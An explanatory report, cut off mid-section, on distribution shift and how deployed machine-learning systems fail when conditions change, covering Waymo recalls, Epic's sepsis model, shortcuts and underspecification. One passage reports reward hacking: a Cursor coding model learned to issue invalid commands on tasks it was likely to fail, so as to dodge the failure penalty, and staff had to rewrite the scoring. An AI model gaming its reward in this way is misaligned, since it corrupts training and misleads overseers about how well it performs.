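# How Deployed AI Systems Fail to Adapt When Their Environment Changes

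## What is distribution shift, and what counts as adapting to it?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train a machine-learning system and the data the system receives in use. Developers train such a system by adjusting a large set of numbers, called its weights, until its outputs match a collection of examples closely enough, rather than by writing rules by hand.

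Developers usually collect examples, each an input with its right answer, set some aside, and train a model on the rest. They then test the model on the held-out examples and use the score to estimate how well it will perform in the world. If the score satisfies them, they freeze the weights and release the model. The held-out test guards against memorisation, since a model that had only stored its training examples would do badly on new ones. But the held-out examples come from the same collection as the training examples, so the score is a reliable estimate only if future cases also come from that source, independently of one another. Statisticians call this the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. Data from the same source are called in-distribution, and data from a different source are called out-of-distribution.

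*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes how the assumption might fail in a clinic. In August, developers train a pneumonia detector on the previous year's chest X-rays, in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. For several months the model flags about 0.1% of patients. In January it flags 5%. The model is the same, so the X-rays must have changed. But the developers can't determine whether the model is still accurate, or how many patients really have pneumonia, without assuming something about what stayed constant between August and January. Each standard type of shift is a different assumption about what stays constant.

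### Three ways for the data to change

Here, x is the input and y is the right answer. P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y) is how common each answer is. P(y|x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(x|y) is the probability of an input given the answer. Suppose a packing house has a machine that photographs apples and sorts those fit for sale from those to discard.

When the packing house takes on a new orchard with larger apples, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not, because an apple of a given size with a given bruise is as likely to be saleable as before. This is covariate shift. A model that had learned P(y|x) correctly everywhere would still predict well, but real models learn it best where they had many training examples. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) illustrates this with two curves. A flexible curve that follows the true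 relation in the old data also predicts the new data well. A straight line is too simple for that relation, so it benefits from being refit with more weight on the old examples in the region most relevant to the new data. Covariate shift also exposes shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but not in other conditions.

After a wet summer, more of the apple crop is rotten, but rotten apples look the same as before. This is label shift, because P(y) has changed and P(x|y) has not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

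Then the packing house's main customer starts to accept apples with rough brown skin, which used to be thrown away. The same photograph now has a different right answer, so P(y|x) has changed. This is called concept shift, or concept drift if the customer's taste changes gradually. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes it as hard to adapt to in general, because the relation between input and answer has changed in an unknown way. More photographs alone will not help, because somebody has to supply the new answers.

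All of these shifts occur in hospitals. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) give a change in patient demographics as an example of covariate shift, the seasonal rise and fall of flu as an example of label shift, and new medical guidelines as a cause of concept drift.

These categories overlap. Label shift usually changes P(y|x) too. During an epidemic, for example, a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia, even though the symptoms of pneumonia are the same as before. It therefore seems best to reserve "concept shift" for changes in P(y|x) that the new label frequencies don't explain. Different kinds of shift can also occur together. If the packing house replaces its white lamps with yellow ones, every photograph becomes yellower, so the inputs change and a yellowish photograph no longer means what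 it did. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) finds no reason to believe such mixtures are rare, and notes that shifting all the inputs by the same amount is enough to cause one.

A harder problem is that the data may not show which type of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish label shift from covariate shift from the data alone. The January jump in pneumonia alarms might come from an outbreak, or from a kind of patient the clinic rarely treated before. Someone would have to know something about the clinic to tell which.

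### An unchanged model with worse alarms

Label shift is the easiest type to work through with numbers. Suppose a hypothetical test has 80% sensitivity (it flags 80 of every 100 people who have the disease) and 90% specificity (it gives a negative result to 90 of every 100 people who don't). The same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no classifier.

| Per 1,000 people | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
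|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 80 | 8 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 7% |
| Share of all answers that are correct | 89.0% | 89.9% |

The test is the same in both columns. Lipton and colleagues prove that a fixed model keeps the same hit rate and false-alarm rate if the disease produces the same inputs as before, because the model's output depends on the disease only through the input. But more healthy people are now being tested, and they set off more false alarms. A doctor who used to find disease behind nearly half of the alarms now finds it behind one in thirteen. Overall accuracy rises slightly, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would see an improvement.

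Because the test still flags 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it, the disease rate can be worked out from the share of people flagged. If r is the disease rate, that share must equal 0.8r + 0.1(1 − r). In the second column the test flags 107 people in 1,000, and solving 0.107 = 0.1 + 0.7r gives r = 0.01, the true rate, without any new diagnoses. Lipton and colleagues' method, Black Box Shift Estimation, extends this calculation to any number of possible answers. It requires that the training data contain every answer that can occur, and that the model's outputs differ enough between answers for the equations to have one solution. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* notes that if a model outputs probabilities, its operators can then use Bayes' rule to correct them for the new rate instead of building a new model.

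All this depends on identifying the shift correctly. If the alarms had dropped because the clinic's patients changed in some other way, the equation would still give an estimate, but it could be wrong. Knowing the new rate also doesn't improve a yes-or-no alarm. Someone still has to act on the new rate, for instance by ordering a second test before treatment.

### Robustness, adaptation and adaptive capacity

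A system is robust to a change if its performance holds up without anyone altering the system. Adaptation is an alteration in the system that restores performance after conditions have changed. Adaptive capacity is the range of changes to which a system can adapt, together with the time and data it needs to adapt and the harm done along the way.

Much of the vocabulary comes from resilience engineering, the study of how hospitals, power grids and similar organisations cope with surprise. Woods (2015) complained that "resilience" had become a hyper-popular word, and sorted its uses into four groups. One treats it as a synonym for robustness. Another treats it as the opposite of brittleness. Woods calls this graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch when a surprise challenges the system's boundaries. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods (2018) adds that resilience refers to a set of capabilities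 for future action, though people too often treat it as a state that a system has achieved. On this view, adaptive capacity concerns what a system could do next, and a record of good performance is weak evidence of it.

The packing house can show how the three come apart. Imagine three sorting machines, all facing the switch from white lamps to yellow.

- The manufacturer trained the first machine under lamps of every colour and then sealed it. It goes on sorting correctly under yellow light, but if the customer changes the standard for brown skin, no one can alter it. It is robust to lamps, has never adapted, and has no capacity to.
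- The second machine failed under yellow light until a technician used its one spare calibration slot, which nobody can overwrite. It has adapted, and it has also used up its capacity; the next change of lamp will defeat it.
- The third machine stands in a room where the lamps are still white. Yellow light would ruin its sorting, so it is not robust, and it has not yet adapted to anything. But its operators can recalibrate it for any lamp or any customer in an hour, with fifty labelled apples.

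An inspector who visited on an ordinary day would find all three sorting equally well.

### Where the adapting happens

A system built around a learned model can adapt through changes to the model's weights, its context, or the people and processes around it.

Changing a model's weights means training it further. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank the weights as the place where storing something new takes the most resources and recall is most stable. New training can also overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and some kinds of long training reduce plasticity, the network's ability to learn new things.

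Context is everything a model receives along with a request, including instructions, examples, documents and notes from earlier work. A large language model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, can behave quite differently after reading a page of corrections, even though its weights haven't changed. This is called in-context adaptation. *Learning, Fast and Slow* treats the weights as "slow" and the context as "fast". Context is easy to change and a person can read it, but it has a length limit and disappears when the session ends unless an outside memory stores it and feeds it back. Hou and colleagues count a change during use as learning only if it persists. By that criterion, a model that reasons for longer about one question and then returns to its earlier state hasn't learned anything. They also cite a problem with stored context, which is that a hard-won improvement can be silently undone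 when a summary of past work omits the reason for it.

The people and processes include the doctor who discounts an alarm in a quiet month, the engineer who collects new examples and retrains the model, and the manager who withdraws the product. This part is often the least developed. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after release.

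Current language-model products adapt mainly through their context and through updates made by people. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes their life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Conversations with users do not change the weights. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, it is looking up text in its context. Developers may collect feedback, then train, evaluate and release a new version in separate phases. This helps safety testing because users get the same model that evaluators examined, whereas a model that learned in use would gradually diverge from the one tested. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) draws a parallel with control engineering, where a fixed model counts as time-invariant and one that keeps learning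 as time-varying.

Agents, language models that carry out tasks by using software tools, follow the same pattern. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes it to the cost and complexity of continual weight updates, and concludes that all adaptation must therefore come from the input. In October, *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) still described deployed agents as largely static. Within that limit, agents can still improve a good deal by using memory. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), The Memory Company paired two frozen models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, with an external store that turned feedback on each task into written rules. Success rates rose over repeated trials as the store filled, but stayed flat for the same models without it. The company measured these results itself, and its name suggests that it sells this approach, so the results show that the approach can work but not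 much about how widely it applies.

Not every deployed system's weights stay frozen. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* names social media algorithms, with some hesitation, as systems that already learn continuously. A clearer case is Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company turns users' responses into a training signal, adjusts all the weights, checks the result against its evaluations, and can release a new version about every five hours. Each version is still fixed while it serves users, so Cursor is running the ordinary cycle of retraining and release very fast, with people still involved. At one stage, the training process discarded examples that contained an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let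 it avoid the penalty for failing, and staff had to rewrite the scoring.

### Whose adaptation is it?

Whether Composer itself adapts or people keep adapting it depends on what one counts as part of the system, and the literature does not agree on that.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, defines adaptation narrowly. He considers a system adaptive only to the extent that it performs well across many tasks without settings that a human must choose. He argues that prompting, fine-tuning and retrieval fail this standard because someone picks the prompt, the learning rate and the documents: "The human has been moved, not removed." By that measure, he finds today's most sophisticated models as rigid in structure as the narrow systems before them. Ullrich and colleagues use a definition of an AI system from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, that also starts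 with the machine: "a machine-based system".

Infrastructure researchers define the system much more broadly. Van der Merwe, Biggs and Preiser (2018) argue that services such as electricity emerge from equipment, people and governing institutions together, and that resilient equipment alone is not enough. On that view, the engineers who retrain a model are as much a part of the system as its weights, so it is a mistake to call the model brittle because they do the adapting. In their survey, Hou and colleagues count rule files that developers revise by hand among the places where a system can accumulate capability, but they leave open whether such hand-tuned engineering already amounts to a learning mechanism.

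This dispute is partly over words, since both sides could agree on every fact about Composer and still disagree. But the choice of boundary matters. The narrow boundary, which includes only the software, suits a comparison between two models because it stops a well-staffed company from presenting its engineers' work as a property of its software. The wide boundary, which also includes the people around the software, seems better for judging whether a particular hospital is safe with a particular model, since the whole arrangement affects patients. People who use the wide boundary need to check that the staff are there, a step they can easily skip. A hospital with no surveillance plan cannot count on its staff to notice that 93 alarms in 100 are now false.

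## How have deployed systems failed when conditions changed?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. Between late 2025 and November 2026, its cars repeatedly had problems in situations their software did not handle. These cases are unusually well documented because a US carmaker that finds a safety defect must file a report with the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes it. Waymo writes its own filings, however, and schools, police and journalists sometimes describe the events differently. A Waymo "recall" is a remote software update, since the company owns all the cars.

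### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded away its stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this behaviour to its software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and with the new predictions, the older feature sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way. The car then moved off to clear the path.

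On this account, the older feature was receiving different inputs than before even though school buses had not changed, so Waymo had in effect created a distribution shift inside its own software.

Waymo's field monitoring caught the September event, and its engineers found the cause in October. Outsiders noticed too. An Atlanta television station aired a video in September, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), and the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November, ahead of its normal release schedule. In December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

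The fix did not end the violations. Austin's school police gave Waymo a video from 1 December that they said showed a car passing a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute (FOX Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). Waymo told the broadcaster that its updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, the latest on 12 January. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it would (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Austin's school police chief said that Waymo refused.

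In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after the fix. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo said it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car gets a citation only if somebody catches the violation.

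Waymo's explanation of the cause may also be incomplete. Atlanta's public schools reported six violations between May and November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If any of those happened before the August release, something else must have caused them.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it should cross. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests came in so fast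 that a backlog formed. Some cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on, and others stopped in the middle of the junction.

Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller outages. A simple queue shows why they might suddenly stop working. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. At 500 requests an hour, hardly any car waits. At 700 an hour, the backlog grows by 100 every hour, and after three hours a car that sends a new request waits half an hour. Cars usually run into problems more or less independently, so their requests are spread over the day, but the power cut gave much of the fleet the same problem at once.

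Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so workers may have needed to free particular cars first, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. That is hard to arrange if the remote-assistance system treats every car separately.

The problem was obvious. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive and asked him to take the cars off the streets, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later. It then began telling its cars about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue for human checks, but it means that people check fewer crossings.

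None of Waymo's later reported problems involved a blackout on that scale, so outsiders can't tell whether the change would work in another one. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the Cyprus Mail that regulators should now demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the federal regulator, wanted a guarantee of backup remote staff.

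### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek. The fault was in how the software responded to the water it had detected. On faster roads, the software might only slow the car when it should have stopped it.

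That same day, Waymo began using weather-based limits and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. It recalled all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles. The restriction was temporary, and the final remedy was still in development, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026).

A restriction of this kind depends on somebody knowing that a flood is coming. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta, much of it during rush hour. The streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any warning and before Waymo's internal triggers had taken effect, the company said in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), Rachael Knudsen, a video journalist who was in one of the cars, describes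 a 20-minute commute that took two and a half hours because the car got stuck in water three times. The last time, the car took the right lane even though traffic was getting through more easily in the left.

The storm completely submerged several ordinary cars, and Waymo said that only one of its own needed recovery. The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as a burst water main, but Waymo didn't answer. The company suspended its Atlanta service for a week and also paused service in four Texas cities.

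On 18 November a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo had been watching the storm for hours and had reduced the number of cars on the road, but the mayor said at least five still got stuck (Infobae, *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco*, 2026). When another storm approached five days later, Waymo stopped the service before the storm arrived (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026).

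Seven months after the San Antonio flood, Waymo was still relying on keeping its cars off the roads. This counts as adaptation if the system includes the people who watch the forecast, and it probably made passengers safer. But there is little public evidence that the software itself had become better at dealing with water.

### Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, which exposed its cars to closed ramps and coned-off lanes at high speed. In April 2026 six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where people were working.

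In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the failures to software that sometimes didn't recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company took its cars off freeways again and wrote an update that addressed both faults and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and every car had the update by 29 June.

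By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one incident, three cars entered a construction zone south of San Francisco. The next day another car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break, in which officers weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (The Straits Times) reports that a video of the attempt spread widely.

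California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November as an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department noted the construction-zone incidents had recurred after Waymo took corrective action in May. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed another recall but had no remedy yet. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

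On the same day, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars respond to officers who direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a crash on 8 May, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises. A car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car pulled forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. A human driver would presumably have remembered the instruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November. That is too recent to judge the result.

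Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that cases like these were bound to be the hard part, because driving is a social activity as well as a rule-following one. Police officers override the posted rules and improvise new ones, and he expects Waymo will have to solve such situations one at a time. The freeway record fits that view fairly well. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo worked on how the cars handled announced closures, and the next group of cars drove in between the cones. The record is also consistent with the June update simply not being very good.

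### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless good. In late 2025 the company reported that, in the cities where it operates, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo compiled those figures itself, but NPR notes that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer. By September 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes. The *Los Angeles Times* analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

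Waymo's good safety record is compatible with its recalls. An average over more than a hundred million miles mostly reflects ordinary roads in ordinary weather, so a system could do very badly in floods without changing the average much. Crash statistics also leave out failures that happen not to cause a collision. By Waymo's account, these include the school-bus behaviour and the closed-lane incidents. The average is probably a good guide for someone choosing between a Waymo and a human driver on a dry afternoon, but it is much less useful to a city official deciding whether the cars should run during a storm.

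### A sepsis model that was already weak

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that scores patients' risk of developing it. Researchers usually evaluate such scores by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

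Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for an early version. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation, a test by people other than the developer on patients of their own. Across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, they found 0.63. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, bring these results together with later ones:

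| Version and test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Early version, Epic's own figures | 0.76–0.83 |
| Early version, Wong and colleagues' validation | 0.63 |
| Early version, predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| The same, without predictions made after staff had begun to plan treatment | 0.47 |
| Updated version | 0.82–0.92 |
| Updated version, predictions made before staff ordered relevant tests or antibiotics, or before patients met the criteria | 0.80–0.90 |

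The model was already performing poorly at Michigan before COVID-19 brought a new kind of patient into the wards. The patients in Wong and colleagues' validation entered hospital in 2018 and 2019, so the pandemic can't explain the result. Nobody has shown that the model ever performed well there, so a change in conditions may not be the cause.

In a separate study of 24 US hospitals, Wong and colleagues counted the model's alerts around the start of the first COVID-19 wave in spring 2020. The daily total rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off that April because so many seemed spurious. This is a better candidate for failure under change, but the study didn't check how many alerts were correct. COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The pneumonia clinic's January alarms were ambiguous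 in the same way.

Without the pre-pandemic validation, an observer in 2020 might have blamed COVID-19 for all of the model's errors. Attributing a failure to a changed environment requires an earlier measurement of the model's performance at the same site, and few hospitals seem to have one.

The table also suggests why the early version did so poorly. When researchers excluded predictions made after staff had begun to plan treatment, its score fell below that of a coin toss. The model seems to have been picking up doctors' suspicions from the records. Yang and colleagues warn that such a model may do worse at hospitals where staff have different routines.

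The updated version loses only about 0.02 in a similar test, so it appears to rely far less on what the doctors already suspect. But its scores come from separate studies, so the difference from 0.63 doesn't measure the improvement exactly. Good scores in ordinary times also don't show how the new version would perform in another pandemic.

### The 2022 study of ageing models

In the 2022 paper *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Daniel Vela and colleagues tried to measure how common such decline is, which single cases can't show. They took 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, and paired each with four standard kinds of model, which made 128 pairs. For each pair they trained a model on a year of past data, froze it, and tested it on later data. They repeated this thousands of times with different starting points and gaps between training and testing.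 Performance got worse with age in 91% of the pairs.

The researchers simulated ageing by replaying real historical data to see how each model would have performed. Nobody was using the models. The method isolates the effect of time well because the model stays the same while only the test date changes. Thousands of repeats also make it unlikely that one strange month explains the result. Some models declined gradually, while others held steady for a long time before failing suddenly. Different models could also age differently on the same data, so changes in the world alone do not determine how fast performance falls.

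The 91% is a share of the pairs chosen for the study, though people often repeat it as the share of deployed systems that fail. The datasets were not a random sample from systems in use. A measurable decline may also be too small to matter. Because nobody was operating the models, the study can't show how often staff would have noticed a decline and retrained the model in time. The models were also small by today's standards and did not include large language models.

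### What case evidence can settle

Waymo's failures are prominent partly because they're easy to see. The cars drive on public streets, passers-by film them, and the law requires the company to report defects. A sepsis model's failures are harder to see, because a patient who deteriorates without an alert looks like any other patient who deteriorates. Dolin and colleagues noted that few registered tools come with a surveillance plan that might reveal such failures. The length of Waymo's record therefore doesn't show that robotaxis fail more often than hospital models. Successes are even less visible, and the public knows about the 7,000 dark signals only because Waymo had a reason to publish the number.

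Cases also rarely come with a failure rate. Waymo links 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 to its school-bus fault. Its cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, so there was roughly one such citation per 1.2 million miles. But police don't see every violation, and NHTSA thought there had probably been others.

The failure rate should also be calculated per stopped school bus the cars met, not per mile, but the recall filing does not disclose how many they met. The cars failed one time in ten if they met 120 stopped buses, but one time in a thousand if they met 12,000. A rate of one in ten would be a reason to take the cars off the road at once, while one in a thousand might be better than human drivers manage. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the filing does not include those figures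 either.

Cases are much better evidence about whether a particular correction worked. A company that has just fixed a fault knows what to look for and has a strong reason to look, so a recurrence is informative, as it was with the closed lanes in autumn. One recurrence is enough to show that a fix was incomplete. A period without a recurrence is harder to interpret, because the condition that caused the fault may not have come up again.

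## Why does a model that tests well break when conditions change?

A model can pass a held-out test with a rule that works only because of how people happened to collect the data. When those circumstances change, the rule stops working, but a model with fixed weights keeps applying it.

### Shortcuts

Suppose the packing house trains its sorting machine on photographs of apples, half of them fit for sale. The model can use two features, the condition of the skin and the colour of the conveyor belt behind the apple. The skin gives the right answer 80% of the time under any conditions. In the training photographs, the belt gives the right answer 95% of the time, because staff usually put good apples on a green belt and bad ones on a grey belt. The two features give wrong answers independently of each other. Once the machine is in use, staff put apples on whichever belt is free, and the belt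 gives the right answer only 50% of the time.

| Per 1,000 apples | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Skin and belt both right | 760 | 400 |
| Only the belt right | 190 | 100 |
| Only the skin right | 40 | 400 |
| Neither right | 10 | 100 |
| Correct if the model follows the belt | 950 | 500 |
| Correct if the model follows the skin | 800 | 800 |

The choice between the two features matters only for apples on which they disagree. In training there are 230 of these, and the belt predicts 190 of them correctly. The most accurate rule therefore follows the belt and ignores the skin, scoring 95%. In use, the same rule scores 50%, no better than chance, while a rule based on the skin would still have scored 80%.

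Training produced the best rule for the available data. The model also scores 95% on the held-out photographs because they come from the same two belts. If a developer hid the belt from the model, the score would drop by 15 points. More photographs of the same kind would only add evidence that the belt is a good guide.

An apple with bad skin on a green belt had an 83% chance of being saleable in training but has a 20% chance after deployment. For a model that sees only skin and belt color, this is concept shift. A person who could examine the whole apple would say that nothing about apples had changed.

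Medicine has several real examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show, so the best-scoring model has to use it. But the ink would be missing if the model were used before a doctor had examined the patient. *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) lists shortcuts that COVID-19 models learned from chest X-rays, including hospital tags and the word "portable", presumably because staff take portable machines to patients too ill to move. The early Epic sepsis model apparently depended on doctors' suspicions, which looks like the same problem.

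### Underspecification

The belt rule won because it scored better in training, but two rules can also tie. If the skin had also been right 95% of the time, either rule would have scored 95%, and no combination of the two could have done better. In use, one rule would have kept its score and the other would have fallen to 50%. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with about the same held-out score. Which model the developer gets then depends on something other than the data, such as the random numbers that set the weights before training.

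They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, β (the number of people each infected person infects per day at the start) and D (the number of days a person stays infectious). Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early case counts can be used to estimate that difference but not β or D separately. If the rate is 0.2, β could be 0.3 with D at 10 days, or 0.7 with D at 2 days. Both pairs fit the early counts equally well, but at the peak, about 30% of the population is ill at once with the first pair and under 5% with the second. The forecasts diverge only when the epidemic starts to run out of people to infect, a stage the early data don't cover.

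To look for the same thing in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. Their accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. With that much spread, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about ten points apart. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

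The seed explains only the differences between the copies, however, and these were much smaller than the failure they all shared. The average copy lost 56 points, and the choice of seed usually changed that loss by two or three. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the copies averaged 25.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of just 0.2 points. D'Amour and colleagues reply that changing the seed produces only a few of the models a training procedure could return, so the experiment probably understates the problem.

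Underspecification is at least easier to fix than a shortcut that improves the held-out score. The team also studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, and found that copies differed in how much they relied on when staff ordered blood tests, which partly depends on hospital routine. In a preliminary test, a version trained without the time stamps scored just as well on held-out patients. By contrast, removing the belt colour lowers the held-out score by 15 points, so a developer who chooses models by that score alone would keep the colour.

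### Predicting effects and predicting causes

The skin is a more durable guide than the belt because its link to rot has a more stable cause. Ullrich and colleagues cite the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that when two things are statistically related, either one causes the other or something else causes both. Rot damages an apple's skin wherever the apple is. The belt colour was related to rot only because somebody looked at the apple before choosing a belt, and staff can change that habit at any time.

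*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses causal reasoning to work out which changes leave P(y|x), the probability of an answer given the input, intact. It assumes that how a cause produces its effect doesn't depend on how common the cause is, so either can change without the other.

Some models predict an effect from its cause. The packing house might use the temperature of the storeroom to predict how quickly apples will rot. If the storeroom gets warmer, the result is covariate shift, in which P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same, because a given temperature still affects apples in the same way.

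Other models work backwards from an effect to its cause. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image and the model has to infer the intention from it. Diagnosing a disease from its symptoms has the same structure. If the cause becomes rarer, it still produces the same effects, so P(x|y) stays the same but P(y|x) changes. This is label shift, and it made the alarms of the earlier disease test less reliable. For such problems, Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modelling P(x|y) and using Bayes' rule to combine it with the frequency of each answer, so that only the frequencies need updating when they change.

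If a change alters how the cause produces the effect, P(y|x) generally changes in both kinds of problem. For example, a new variety of apple that rots faster at every temperature would make the storeroom predictions inaccurate.

Their argument covers one cause and one effect with no hidden influence on both, and they present it as a source of insight, without proving theorems. *Causality for Machine Learning*, a 2019 retrospective on this work, says that machine-learning classifiers more often seemed to predict causes from effects. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) deals with models that predict from both causes and effects, as a lung-cancer model would if it used a patient's smoking history and cough. It also points out that covariate shift is an untestable assumption that carries implicit claims about causes, so a developer who assumes it makes those claims too, perhaps without noticing.

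### Why unlabelled data are not enough

A deployed system constantly collects new inputs, but the correct answers for those inputs are slow and expensive to get. A model that could adapt from the inputs alone would therefore be convenient.

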